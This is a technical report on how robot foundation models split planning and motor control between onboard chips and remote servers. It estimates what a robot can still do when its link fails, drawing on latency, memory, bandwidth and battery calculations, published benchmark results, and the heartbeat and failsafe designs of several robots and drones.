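# How much competence a robot keeps when cut off from data-center models

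## How robots divide work between onboard computers and data centers

A robot foundation model is a large neural network, trained on images, text and recordings of robots at work, that lets one robot carry out many different tasks from spoken or written instructions. Traditional factory robots repeat movements that engineers programmed in advance, while a robot with a foundation model can take the instruction "clear the table" in an unfamiliar kitchen and generate the movements itself.

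Large models take a great deal of computation, and a battery-powered robot can carry only a small part of a data center's computing power. Many developers therefore split the work between a large, slow model on remote servers, which reasons about the task, and a smaller, faster one on the robot, which moves the body. Others run everything on the robot, or nearly everything on the servers. *Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the field as divided over the choice. Any estimate of what a robot can do without its connection has to start with which models run on the robot and which run on the servers.

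### One instruction, from goal to movement

Suppose someone asks the robot to clear a table that has a mug, a plate and some used napkins on it. The instruction goes first to the planner, the slower model that breaks a goal into steps. The planner uses the camera images to choose a step, such as "put the mug in the dish bin". This choice requires general knowledge, such as that used napkins are trash but plates aren't, and that a mug half full of coffee needs emptying first.

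The step then passes to the policy, the model that controls the robot's movement. This is usually a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-billion-parameter VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. It receives images from up to four cameras, the positions of the robot's joints and the text of the current step. In one pass it produces an action chunk of 50 commands. Most of the company's robots carry out 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second of movement. The robot uses only the first 15 or 25 commands before a new chunk, computed from newer images, replaces the rest. The model computes the new chunk while the arm is still moving. Otherwise, the robot would stand idle between chunks (*Kairos*, 2026).

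Motor controllers carry out the commands. On a fixed arm, the controller can simply compare each joint's commanded position with its measured position and move the joint to reduce the difference. A humanoid also has to keep its balance, because reaching for a mug shifts its weight. *CLIFT* (2026) describes a humanoid whose VLA sets targets for the arms and hands, along with a walking speed and a heading, in chunks of 1.6 seconds. A separate learned controller converts these into commands for every joint and maintains balance.

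Afterwards the planner checks new images to see whether the mug is in the bin, because a gripper can close exactly as commanded and still miss the handle. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a framework paper from the group Grid Robotics, includes this check in its definition of the planning layer, which has to choose the next step and judge whether the last one worked. If the mug is still on the table, the planner orders another attempt, perhaps from a different side. Otherwise it moves on to the plate.

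### Why the planner tolerates delay

According to Grid Robotics, body control runs at roughly 50 to 1,000 updates a second and policies run at about 5 to 200. A frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) takes several seconds to tens of seconds for each planning decision. On the hardest routes of RT-Safe, a simulated city whose clock keeps running while the model computes its decision, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 7.7 seconds per decision. Models trained specifically for planning can make about one decision a second.

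A network between the layers with a round-trip time of 100 milliseconds would add a little over 1% to a decision that takes 7.7 seconds. An instruction such as "put the mug in the dish bin" would also still be right a few seconds later, even if someone had nudged the mug. But the same 100 milliseconds spans five commands from a policy that issues 50 a second, and 20 corrections from a balance controller that runs at 200 updates a second. A stumbling robot can't wait that long for a correction. In people, the reflexes that support recovery from a trip begin 60 to 140 milliseconds after it, according to figures that Grid Robotics cites.

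Stale information is a problem for the fast layers. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) points out that a remote model's result describes the scene at the moment the camera captured it. The scene may have changed by the time the robot acts. The robot can wait for a newer result, which slows its control, or use the old one and risk reaching for an object that has moved.

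Action chunks soften this. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, give the condition for continuous movement with DreamZero, a robot model from the chipmaker NVIDIA: the next chunk has to be ready before the current one runs out. With a remote server, and a request that leaves as the current chunk begins, the condition becomes

$$t_{\text{network}} + t_{\text{queue}} + t_{\text{model}} < \frac{H}{f}$$

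where $H$ is the number of commands in a chunk and $f$ the number the robot carries out per second. The left side adds up the time on the network, the wait for a free processor and the computation itself. DreamZero's chunks hold 48 commands at 30 a second, so the limit is 1.6 seconds. Meeting it only keeps the robot moving, though. Reacting to a mug that has started to slide takes a much fresher chunk, and Ye and colleagues therefore aim for a computing time below about 200 milliseconds.

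Balance and joint control cannot tolerate any network delay, but a policy that outputs actions in chunks can tolerate some. Chiam and colleagues write that the action layer can tolerate none, which is too strong for such a policy. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 with simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds so that its movements would stay smooth when results came late. Developers can therefore run the policy on a server if the connection is good, while the motor controllers stay on the robot.

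### Three arrangements in use

The humanoid maker Figure runs its models entirely on the robot. Figure's announcement of *Helix* describes two models on two low-power onboard processors. The larger, with seven billion parameters, reads the camera images and the spoken command seven to nine times a second and writes a summary of the intended behavior into shared memory. The smaller, with 80 million parameters, reads the latest summary and sends commands to the upper body 200 times a second, without waiting for a new summary. During training, Figure offset the two models' inputs in time to match the delay between them in operation, so the smaller model learned to work from slightly old summaries. On its current product page, Figure says its newer robot, Figure 03, also handles perception, movement and reasoning on board.

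Such a robot should lose little competence when cut off from the data center, unless a remote model writes its prompts. Helix's larger model outputs a string of numbers that nobody can read as a step in a plan, and Grid Robotics does not count it as a planner unless experiments show that it makes a planner's decisions. In Figure's demonstration, two robots put away groceries in response to prompts such as an order to hand a bag of cookies to the robot on the right. The announcement does not specify who or what wrote those prompts.

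Google sells the planner separately. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a model that plans a task, hands each step to the developer's chosen VLA, tracks progress on video and retries failed steps. It can also use Google Search. Developers reach the model through the Gemini API, so it needs a network connection. Even when connected, it often misjudges progress. When asked which of five bands of task progress a video frame belonged to, it chose correctly 57.4% of the time.

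Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* page lists a full-size VLA for controlling movement and a lighter version for the robot's own hardware. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, presents the lighter version, On-Device 2, as the choice for robots that must work without an internet connection. A robot that combines On-Device 2 with the remote planner would lose the planner when the link fails but would still have On-Device 2 to control its movement.

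Some robots depend on outside computers even for the policy. In *TANGO* (2026), a Unitree G1 humanoid streams its camera images to a server, the VLA there returns chunks of motion, and a tracking controller carries them out at about 200 updates a second. π0.7 and DreamZero also need data-center processors. Ai and colleagues run π0.7 on one NVIDIA H100, at 38 to 127 milliseconds per pass. A second model can generate images of how the scene should look a few seconds ahead, which takes 1.25 seconds on four more H100s while the policy keeps moving the arms. Because most of the training examples lacked these images, π0.7 can work without them, though it follows unusual instructions better with them. DreamZero has 14 billion parameters and predicts video of the near future together with the movement. An unoptimized version took 5.7 seconds per chunk on a single processor, and Ye and colleagues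 cut that to about 150 milliseconds on NVIDIA's newer GB200 chips.

Developers do not always disclose where their models run. Google's announcement, for example, does not give a location for the full-size Gemini Robotics 2 VLA. The π0.7 and DreamZero papers name the processors when reporting speed, but not where they are. Chiam and colleagues place both models off the robot, which is very likely correct given the power these chips draw, but "off the robot" could mean the next room or another state. Physical Intelligence has certainly used remote computers, since its latency table for a mobile robot with an earlier, smaller model attributes 21 of the 139 milliseconds of total delay to the network. A case study by Modal, a cloud provider that hosts some of this work, reports that Physical Intelligence uses both processors attached to each robot and remote ones that add 10 to 15 milliseconds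 of network overhead. An assessor therefore cannot tell from the company's name alone what a given robot would lose if disconnected.

### Four meanings of "cut off"

Where a robot's processors are matters because the robot can lose access to its data center in different ways. The mildest case is a slow link, where answers arrive late. Physical Intelligence tested this by adding 100 and then 200 milliseconds of artificial delay to its own system. With 200 milliseconds added, a mobile robot acted on information more than a third of a second old.

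A robot that loses its connection to the data center may still reach a local server, a computer in the same building or vehicle that can run larger models than the robot can carry. Chiam and colleagues assume a 10-millisecond round trip to such a server, so delay is a small problem, and the robot's competence depends more on which models are installed on the server.

Robots that can communicate only with other nearby robots can share what they have seen or divide up a job, but none of them can reach a bigger computer. Cooperating does not by itself give any of them a stronger planner.

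A completely isolated robot has only its own sensors and processors and the last instruction it received. The table shows each of the three arrangements under the four conditions. Its entries are deduced from where each model runs, and tests could prove some of them wrong.

| Condition | Everything onboard | Remote planner, onboard policy | Remote policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow link | Little change | New steps arrive late | Movement relies on older images and stalls if a chunk arrives too late |
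| Local server only | Little change | Planning continues if the server holds a substitute planner | Normal movement if the server holds the policy |
| Other robots only | Robots can still coordinate | The policy works; another robot may supply steps | Motor control only, unless another robot can run the policy |
| Complete isolation | The policy works from the last instruction | The policy works from the last step | Motor control only |

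### Retained competence

Retained competence puts a number on the loss. For a task $T$ and a condition of disconnection $c$,

$$R(T, c) = \frac{\text{performance on } T \text{ under } c}{\text{performance on } T \text{ when connected}}$$

If a robot clears a table in 80 of 100 attempts with its data center and in 60 of 100 without it, its retained competence is 0.75. This figure applies only to clearing that table without the data center.

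Two tasks in the π0.7 experiments show why. Ai and colleagues gave the robot a coarse instruction to take out the trash, and it fetched the bin from under the sink, removed the old bag, fitted a new one and put the bin back. For toasting a bagel, which did not appear in the training data, they coached the model through a series of detailed instructions. If a data-center planner supplied that coaching, while the policy and the small model that picks its steps both ran on the robot, then losing the link should leave retained competence near 1 for the trash and close to 0 for the bagel. Ai and colleagues did not cut any links to test this. The robot could later improve on the bagel, because developers can use a record of the coaching to train the small step-picking model, which then guides the policy without outside help.

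The ratio of disconnected to connected performance can mislead on its own. If one robot's success rate falls from 20% to 18% when it is disconnected, and another's falls from 95% to 57%, the first robot's ratio is 0.9 and the second's is 0.6. But the second robot still succeeds about three times as often when disconnected. Reports of the ratio should therefore include both underlying figures and state whether they measure success or speed, since a disconnected robot may complete just as many tasks but take twice as long over each.

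Grid Robotics warns that many evaluations of robots with frontier-model planners pause the simulated world while the planner runs. On a real table, objects can move during an 18-second decision, so a score from such a test can overstate how well the connected robot would perform. Dividing the disconnected robot's score by an overstated connected score makes the loss from disconnection look larger than it is.

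## Finding out what a robot can run on its own hardware

Measuring retained competence directly requires a robot, a link that someone can switch off, and many repeated attempts. An assessor without these can still work out what the robot's own computer can run. The assessor first lists the robot's functions, then does mostly arithmetic on memory, speed and battery life, and checks the results against published measurements.

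### The inventory

*Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025) divides a humanoid's software into four layers: the interface to sensors and motors, real-time control, perception and movement planning, and high-level reasoning. A developer can split one of these layers between the robot and a server, so it's better for an inventory to list each function separately. The table does this for an imaginary table-clearing robot with an onboard policy and a remote planner.

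| Function | Where it normally runs | Possible onboard substitute | Result if there is no substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance and joint control | Robot | Not needed | No change |
| Navigation around obstacles | Robot | Not needed | No change |
| Map of rooms and objects | Server | Mapping software with slower updates | The robot relies on its last map |
| Planning | Data center | A smaller planner, if it fits | The robot has only its last step |
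| Manipulation | Robot | Not needed | No change |
| Speech | Data center | A small speech model or a stored task list | The robot takes no new spoken instructions |

An entry in the third column should name a particular model and the computer that would run it. "A smaller planner" is a guess until someone has checked that such a planner fits on the computer and can control this robot.

Functions also depend on each other. If the planner finds the dish bin by looking it up in a map on the server, moving the planner onto the robot achieves little unless the map moves too. But losing some functions hardly matters. For example, a robot that received its whole task before the link failed can do without speech.

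The most reliable way to fill in the second column is to disconnect the robot and see which functions stop. An assessor without access to the robot has to infer this from its onboard computer and from tests of similar software on the same hardware.

### What Microsoft and Berkeley measured

The fullest set of such tests is in *Offload or Overload* (Pohland, Foukas and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley. They ran mapping, planning, navigation and manipulation software on computers that a robot could carry and on remote ones. They used three robots: a pair of SO-101 arms (about $300 each); the TurtleBot 4 ($2,000), which has wheels but no arm; and the Stretch 3 ($25,000), which has wheels and an arm.

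The onboard computers were three compact NVIDIA Jetson modules made for robots: an Orin Nano with 8 GB of memory, an AGX Orin with 32 GB and a Thor with 128 GB. For comparison, the researchers used an A100 data-center processor over a network with a round-trip time below 15 milliseconds. They repeated each task 20 times.

In the manipulation task, one SO-101 arm had to pick up a roll of tape and hand it to the other, which had to put it in a box, all within 70 seconds. The policy was a version of π0.5, the predecessor of π0.7, that the researchers had trained further for these arms. The TurtleBot mapped a lab and, in a separate task, had to avoid an obstacle hidden around a corner. The Stretch had to check whether the lab door had been left open. The researchers also timed DreamZero on video of a robot reaching for a frying pan, not on a physical robot.

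| Measure | Remote A100 | Onboard Thor | Onboard AGX Orin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tape handover, success rate | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| π0.5, time per action chunk | about 60 ms | 144 ms | 440 ms |
| Tape handover, average time when successful | about 34 s | about 34 s | about 42 s |
| Mapping 30 seconds of video | Baseline | 59% longer | 383% longer |
| Answering the question about the door | 312 s | 360 s | 511 s |
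| Avoiding the hidden obstacle, success rate | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DreamZero, time per action chunk | 6.2 s | 19.3 s | Does not fit |

Retained competence on the handover, relative to the A100, was therefore 1 on Thor and 0.375 on the Orin, even though the policy was the same. On the Orin, the arms finished each chunk of movements before the next was ready, so they moved in jerks. The extra failures came while the arms were picking up the tape and handing it over, when an error of a few centimeters was enough to drop it. The obstacle task needed much less computation, and only the Orin Nano struggled with it, succeeding 70% of the time. Its map updates sometimes took as long as half a second.

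With 20 attempts each, 80% against 30% means 16 successes against 6. If the two computers were equally good, a gap that wide would turn up in fewer than 1 in 200 such comparisons. The evidence on network delay is much weaker. With π0.5 on a DGX Spark, a desktop workstation, success fell from 80% to 70% when the researchers added a varying delay that averaged 10 milliseconds each way. With the A100 in place of the workstation, success returned to 80%. But that difference is only two attempts, and two equally good systems would show a gap at least that large in more than half of such comparisons. Obstacle avoidance fell from 100% to 80% under the same delay, which is more suggestive but still a difference of only four attempts.

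Even so, the link can affect the connected robot's score. Sending video from the three cameras on the arms without losing detail took about 100 megabits per second. Compression that discards some detail cut this to 12 or 6.5 megabits per second but lowered the success rate. An assessor should therefore test the connected robot over the link it would use in practice. A robot with Thor on board might do as well cut off as it does over a poor connection.

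Memory limits how many functions can run at the same time. The full set, without DreamZero but with the operating system, needed about 50 GB. When Pohland and colleagues measured the main models separately on the A100, π0.5 took 7.9 GB of the processor's memory, the planner's three-billion-parameter model took 7.5 GB, and the three models used for the map together took 7.7 GB. These add up to 23 GB, so counting only these models would miss more than half of the memory needed.

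The full set of models does not fit on the 32 GB Orin. The robot could load each model when it needs it, but loading takes many seconds, which is tolerable between jobs but too slow during a handover. NVIDIA also lists a 64 GB version of the AGX Orin, which should hold the full set.

Functions that fit in memory together can still slow each other down. When π0.5 shared the A100 with the mapping software, its computing time rose by 75% under the default scheduling and by 230% under another setting. Reserving 90% of the processor for π0.5 cut the increase to 3%, but mapping then took more than three times as long. Pohland and colleagues ran this test only on the A100. A 75% increase on Thor would bring π0.5 to about 250 milliseconds per chunk, between the times that gave 80% and 30% success.

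Heat and sensor traffic can slow an onboard computer further. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) points out that camera data and model weights compete for the same memory channels, and that small modules slow down when they overheat. A short bench test can therefore overstate the speed a robot can sustain over hours of work.

### Whether a planner fits

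The planner in the door task had only three billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model. Someone who wants to replace a data-center planner would try something much larger. Its memory requirement is roughly

$$\text{memory} = \text{parameters} \times \text{bytes per parameter}$$

Developers often store parameters at 16 bits, or two bytes, each and can round them to 8 or 4 bits with some loss of accuracy. At 4 bits, or half a byte, 70 billion parameters need 35 GB and a trillion need 500 GB.

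The top Thor module, the T5000, has 128 GB of memory, according to its data sheet (NVIDIA, 2026). The 50 GB set from the Microsoft and Berkeley study would leave 78 GB. A 70-billion-parameter planner fits in that space at 4 bits. At 8 bits it takes 70 GB, which leaves 8 GB for the text and images it is working on, and at 16 bits it needs 140 GB, more than the module's total memory. The cheaper T4000 module has 64 GB, so even the 4-bit planner would fit only if the robot gave up some other functions. The trillion-parameter planner is too large for both modules. According to Chiam and colleagues, the largest language models already have trillions of parameters, so a robot that plans with one cannot carry a copy on board.

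The planner also has to be fast enough. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token the processor has to read the parameters in use from memory. This sets a ceiling:

$$\text{tokens per second} \leq \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{bytes read per token}}$$

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the processor can read per second. Thor's peak is 273 GB per second. A 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up 35 GB, all of which must be read for each token, so it can write at most 7.8 tokens per second. Writing an instruction such as "put the mug in the dish bin" would take about a second, plus the time to process the camera images. If the planner first wrote 500 tokens of reasoning, the robot would wait more than a minute, compared with 7.7 seconds per decision for GPT-6 Astra in the RT-Safe simulation.

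Maheshwari reports a higher speed for a model of this size, 12.6 tokens per second for Llama 3.3 70B on Thor. NVIDIA measured it with up to eight requests running at once, and a single reading of the parameters can serve all of them. A robot making one request at a time doesn't get that benefit, but it could still exceed 7.8 tokens per second with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in one pass.

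Mixture-of-experts models change the calculation more, because they divide most of their parameters into groups, called experts, and use only a few groups for each token. All the experts still have to be in memory, since the next token may need different ones, but the processor reads only those in use. The total number of parameters determines whether the model fits, and the number used per token determines its maximum speed. The table applies both formulas to Thor, with every model at 4 bits.

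| Planner | Memory needed | Read per token | Maximum speed on Thor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters, all in use | 16 GB | 16 GB | 17 tokens/s |
| 70 billion, all in use | 35 GB | 35 GB | 7.8 tokens/s |
| 30 billion, 3 billion in use | 15 GB | 1.5 GB | 182 tokens/s |
| 120 billion, 5 billion in use | 60 GB | 2.5 GB | 109 tokens/s |
| 1 trillion, any number in use | 500 GB | – | Does not fit |

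Maheshwari's measurements support the general pattern. Handling up to eight requests at once, Thor produced 79 tokens per second with Qwen3-32B, which uses all its parameters for each token, and 226 with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about three billion of its 30 billion. The gap should be wider for a single request, because eight requests use different experts and the processor has to read more of the model.

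A planner with 120 billion parameters could thus run on the robot alongside its other functions and write a 500-token answer in about five seconds at the maximum speed. Only tests on long tasks can show whether its plans would be good enough.

### Estimating the speed of a policy

For a policy, the bandwidth formula is only part of the calculation. Processing camera images takes a lot of arithmetic per byte read, so the limit there can be computing power rather than memory bandwidth. Engineers usually estimate the total time by calculating how long the arithmetic and the memory reads would each take for every part of the model, then adding up the longer time from each part.

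The calculation gives a minimum time. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) reports a calculated minimum of 108 milliseconds for its policy on a desktop graphics card, but a measured time of 225 milliseconds. The same calculation gives a minimum of 340 milliseconds on Thor. If the ratio of measured to calculated time were the same there, the policy would take around 700 milliseconds, though a single comparison on different hardware is weak evidence for that.

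A policy's size is a poor guide to its speed. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed 18 openly available VLAs on Thor and found that parameter count explained only 9% of the variation. GR00T N1.7, with 3.1 billion parameters, took 119 milliseconds to produce a chunk, while VLA-0, with 3.8 billion, took 6.3 seconds. VLA-0 writes its movements as text, one token at a time, and needs 208 tokens for each chunk. GR00T instead starts from random numbers and refines the whole chunk in a few passes.

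The type of model also affects how much a newer chip helps. Thor has about five times the computing power of an Orin but only a third more memory bandwidth. *Characterizing VLA Models* reports that a model that reasons and acts token by token ran 1.4 times as fast on Thor, close to the difference in bandwidth. In the tape handover, π0.5 ran three times as fast on Thor as on the Orin, probably because processing images makes up more of its work.

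### Thor against a data-center processor

Chiam and colleagues estimate that Thor has about a tenth of the computing power of a B200, a recent NVIDIA data-center processor, and about a fourteenth of that of the newer B300. The gap matters most for video-predicting models like DreamZero, which need enormous amounts of arithmetic. Thor may be able to run DreamZero faster than the measured 19.3 seconds per chunk, since NVIDIA's optimizations cut the time to about 150 milliseconds on two GB200 chips. Chiam and colleagues estimate that those two chips have roughly 20 times the computing power of one Thor, so perfect optimization would give about three seconds per chunk on Thor. Each chunk covers 1.6 seconds of movement, so the robot would still stand still almost half the time.

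A robot could carry more computing hardware than a Thor alone. NVIDIA sells a developer kit, the IGX Thor, that combines the same chip with a workstation graphics card. The card has 96 GB of memory, and its bandwidth of 1,792 GB per second raises the upper limit for the 70-billion-parameter planner from 7.8 to 51 tokens per second. The card's and the Thor's memory combined can still hold less than half of a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits. The card draws up to 300 watts, in addition to the Thor module's 130 or less.

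### What the computer costs in battery life

The running time of a robot is the energy in its battery divided by the power it draws:

$$\text{hours} = \frac{\text{battery capacity}}{\text{power of the body} + \text{power of the computer}}$$

Chiam and colleagues describe a typical humanoid as having a battery of about 2 kWh and drawing a few hundred watts in normal movement. In the table, each main computer runs at full power and the rest of the robot draws an assumed 300 watts.

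| Main computer | Power of the computer | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Small board that sends camera images to a server | 25 W | 6.2 hours |
| Thor | 130 W | 4.7 hours |
| Thor with the workstation card | 430 W | 2.7 hours |
| One data-center processor | 1,300 W | 1.3 hours |

A Thor at full power reduces this humanoid's running time by about a quarter. In practice the loss would be smaller, because the computer is not always busy. The data sheet also lists settings that limit the module to 120, 90 or 70 watts but make it slower.

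On a small robot, the computer accounts for a larger share of the power use. The Stretch 3 has a 216 Wh battery, and its motors and sensors draw only about 30 watts. With a 6-watt board that only passes data to a server, it would run for six hours. Pohland and colleagues estimate that a large onboard computer can drain the battery up to 160% faster, cutting the running time to about 2.3 hours. They calculated this from the computers' measured power draw, without running the batteries down. They also found that Thor drew only slightly more power than the Orin, so a robot saves little energy by carrying the weaker module.

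By Chiam and colleagues' own figures, a data-center processor would take over an hour to empty a humanoid's battery, although they write that it would take minutes. Battery life alone doesn't rule these processors out for every use, because an operator who needs the robot for a single short job can accept a running time that would be far too short for a warehouse. Their stronger objection is that these processors need liquid cooling and are built for racks.

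### When vendors make the hardware look better than it is

Vendors' specifications and demonstrations tend to make an assessor expect too much of an onboard computer. Maheshwari, writing for NVIDIA, says Thor can perform up to 2,070 trillion operations per second and has 7.5 times the computing power of an Orin. The first figure is for 4-bit numbers and includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Excluding the skipped multiplications lowers it to 1,035 trillion, and Xu and colleagues list 258 trillion for 16-bit numbers. In Maheshwari's own table of language and vision-language models, Thor is 1.3 to 4.9 times as fast as the Orin.

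A claim about speed means little without the size of the model. NVIDIA's *What Are the Best Platforms for Series A Robotics Startups* states that Thor runs the "Mistral 3" family at 52 tokens per second for a single request, but does not specify which model. Thor's memory bandwidth of 273 GB per second lets it read about 5 GB per token at that speed, or about 10 billion parameters at 4 bits. The figure must therefore come from a fairly small model, a mixture-of-experts model with few parameters in use, or a technique such as speculative decoding. It is not evidence that Thor can run a large planner at that speed.

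The same page describes a demonstration at the CES trade show in which a two-armed robot from Franka Robotics ran the VLA GR00T N1.6 entirely on board. If the description is accurate, this policy can control this robot without a data center. NVIDIA doesn't give the task, the number of attempts or the success rate, so we can't tell from the demonstration how much competence the robot kept. A policy can run entirely on board and still fail often, as in the tape handover, where the policy running on the Orin failed 14 times out of 20.

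### When the shipped configuration makes it look worse

A robot's hardware may be capable of more than it achieves with the models and settings it ships with. Using software changes alone, Xu and colleagues cut the time π0.5 took per chunk on Thor from 318 milliseconds with the standard software to 44 milliseconds. They compiled the model into a single program, switched to software written for this kind of model and rounded the weights to 4 bits. The rounding changed the movements slightly, and they compared the movements without testing whether the robot still succeeded as often. The fastest software also exists for only two of the 18 models they timed.

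π0.5 can be made to run faster on the Orin too. *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026) calculates that running unmodified π0.5 at five chunks per second, or 200 milliseconds each, would come close to or exceed what an AGX Orin can do. *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured 297 milliseconds for π0.5 on an Orin, well below the 440 in the Microsoft and Berkeley study. Keeping only 16 tokens from each camera image cut the time to 152 milliseconds, under the 200 in the RhinoVLA calculation, and success in simulation fell only from 96.5% to 95.3%.

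At 152 milliseconds, the Orin is about as fast as Thor was in the tape handover. The 30% success rate is for one configuration of the Orin, so an assessor shouldn't apply it to every robot with that module. However, the 152-millisecond result doesn't show that the success rate would rise to 80%, because the tasks, cameras and settings differed and a real handover may need details that a simulated task does not.

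Even weaker hardware can be enough for a specialized policy. *CT-VAM* (2026) describes one that runs entirely on an Orin NX, a smaller module than the AGX Orin, and controls an arm that pours balls from a container. Its developers changed only the software that executes the model, not its trained weights. According to the paper, long computing times can make the pouring less stable.

A manufacturer chooses a robot's models to suit customers, who care about price, battery life and reliability. A hostile operator that can change the robot's software may instead accept slower work or a shorter running time. It can replace a remote planner with an openly available model that fits in the robot's memory, and remove the functions it doesn't need. This takes skill, because a policy usually needs further training for a particular robot, as π0.5 did for the SO-101 arms, and the operator has to test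 the new combination.

An assessment of such a machine should therefore estimate the competence of both the robot as shipped and the robot running the best set of models its onboard computer could hold. The second estimate should start from the computer itself, because an operator can copy a new model onto the robot in minutes, whereas a larger computer also needs space, power and cooling.

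## What happens in the seconds and minutes after the link is lost

When its link fails, a robot at first has only the commands and instructions that have already arrived. After a timeout, it does whatever its developer programmed it to do without a connection. It may stop a few seconds after the link fails, even if it has room on board for capable models and could have carried on.

### The last chunk and the last step

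A robot whose policy runs on a server runs out of commands first. It can finish its current action chunk, which gives it

$$t_{\text{left}} = \frac{H - n}{f}$$

seconds of movement, where $n$ is the number of commands it has already carried out, and $H$ and $f$ are the chunk's length and the command rate, as before. If π0.7 ran on a server and the link failed halfway through one of its one-second chunks, just before the next was due, the arm would have half a second of movement left. DreamZero's longer chunks would give it at most 1.6 seconds.

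Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Robot Inference* describes software in which a robot that loses its link keeps carrying out the actions left in its queue, then stands idle once the queue is empty. Those actions all depend on images from before the failure. If the robot is reaching for a mug and someone moves it during that time, the gripper closes where the mug used to be.

A robot with an onboard policy and a remote planner can keep working longer than one whose policy is also remote, because it can still react to new images and a step of the plan takes longer than a chunk of actions. It can finish putting the mug in the dish bin, but it won't receive the next instruction, to pick up the plate. If the planner also checked progress, the robot might even keep reaching for a mug that is already in the bin. The plan also becomes less reliable over time, since someone may have carried the bin away.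 A coarse instruction such as "take out the trash" gives the robot more to do than "open the cupboard", provided the onboard policy can follow it.

### Heartbeats and timeouts

Developers have the controlling computer send the robot a message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals so that the robot can distinguish a failed link from a connected planner that has nothing new to send. Each heartbeat restarts a timer on the robot. If the timer reaches its limit, the robot treats the link as lost and begins its link-loss behavior.

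The manual for an industrial robot from Mecademic describes a timer that the controlling program must keep renewing. If the program fails to renew it within a set limit, the robot stops and reports a safety stop, whether the network has failed or the program has frozen. The user can set the limit anywhere from a thousandth of a second to about seven weeks.

Boston Dynamics, which makes the four-legged robot Spot, adds a check that the program at the other end is working. According to the company's *E-Stop Service*, the robot sends a number with each reply, and the next heartbeat must contain the correct response to that number. A wrong response doesn't restart the timer. In an example from the company's *Keepalive Service*, after a missed heartbeat Spot records the event at 10 seconds, begins an automatic return at 15, cuts power to its motors at 25 and turns itself off at 60.

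Drones need different behavior, since one that cuts its motors in the air will fall. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the documentation for a widely used drone autopilot, lists options that include holding position, returning, landing and ignoring the loss. A drone under manual control keeps following the last command it received until the timeout expires, so the documentation recommends a short timeout. Owners can also exempt some automatic flight modes from the failsafe, so one drone might land after losing the link while an identical one finishes its route.

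These timers usually monitor the link to an operator or a controlling program, which may keep working when the data-center model is out of reach. To handle that case, a robot can reject model answers that are too old. *Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity* (Liu, Ohsita and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot that rejects any answer that takes more than 15 seconds. At its top speed of 0.22 meters per second, the robot could move 3.3 meters in that time.

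When remote answers are missing or too old, a robot can switch to a fallback policy instead of stopping. The fallback is an onboard model or simpler program that might continue the task less skillfully, or only put down whatever the robot is holding. It has to be stored on the robot, and preferably loaded into memory, before the link fails.

### CloudEdgeVLA and late answers

Developers can also make a policy more tolerant of late server responses. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* presents CloudEdgeVLA, a policy split between a server and the robot. A seven-billion-parameter model on the server takes a camera image and the instruction and returns a block of numbers, called a feature, that represents the task and the scene. The robot runs a small vision model on its current camera image. A small network called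 the action head combines that model's output with the newest feature received to produce a sequence of movements, so the robot never waits for the server. If the object it is reaching for moves, the current image shows the new position even though the feature describes the old scene.

The action head has to learn to work with features of different ages, and the developers use paired-frame training for this. For a given moment in a recorded demonstration, they take the current image and another from 1 to 20 control steps earlier. The server model turns each image into a feature. The action head combines each feature with the same current view, and both times it has to predict the movement that the demonstration contains for the current moment. Training minimizes

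$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\lVert \hat{a}_{\text{fresh}} - a_t \rVert_1 + \lambda\,\lVert \hat{a}_{\text{stale}} - a_t \rVert_1$$

where $a_t$ is the demonstrated movement, $\hat{a}_{\text{fresh}}$ and $\hat{a}_{\text{stale}}$ are the predictions from the new and old features, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the old one. The weight starts at zero and rises during the early part of training.

An object's exact position 20 steps ago is a poor guide to the right movement now, but the goal is usually the same. Training therefore favors features that represent the goal, while exact positions come from the current image. The developers note that their method encourages this division but does not guarantee it.

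CloudEdgeVLA was tested on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten manipulation tasks each, and each task was run 50 times per setting. Each test had a maximum delay, and the actual delays were drawn at random from one step up to that maximum. The policy was compared with OpenVLA-OFT, which it is built on, and with VLASH, which accounts for delay by estimating the robot's own state at the moment the movement will begin. The table gives the average success rate over the four suites, with the rate for the long-task suite in brackets.

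| Policy | No delay | Up to 10 steps | Up to 20 steps | Up to 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.9% (93.4%) | 12.2% (8.4%) | 1.4% (1.4%) | 0% (0%) |
| VLASH | 96.8% (93.5%) | 56.3% (45.6%) | 12.7% (9.2%) | 1.7% (0%) |
| CloudEdgeVLA | 96.0% (91.7%) | 91.0% (83.2%) | 87.7% (78.1%) | 73.5% (63.8%) |

The comparison with OpenVLA-OFT is lopsided because that policy received only old images and wasn't trained to handle them. VLASH, which was designed for delay, is a fairer comparison. CloudEdgeVLA's result at delays of up to 40 steps is impressive because it was trained on delays of no more than 20.

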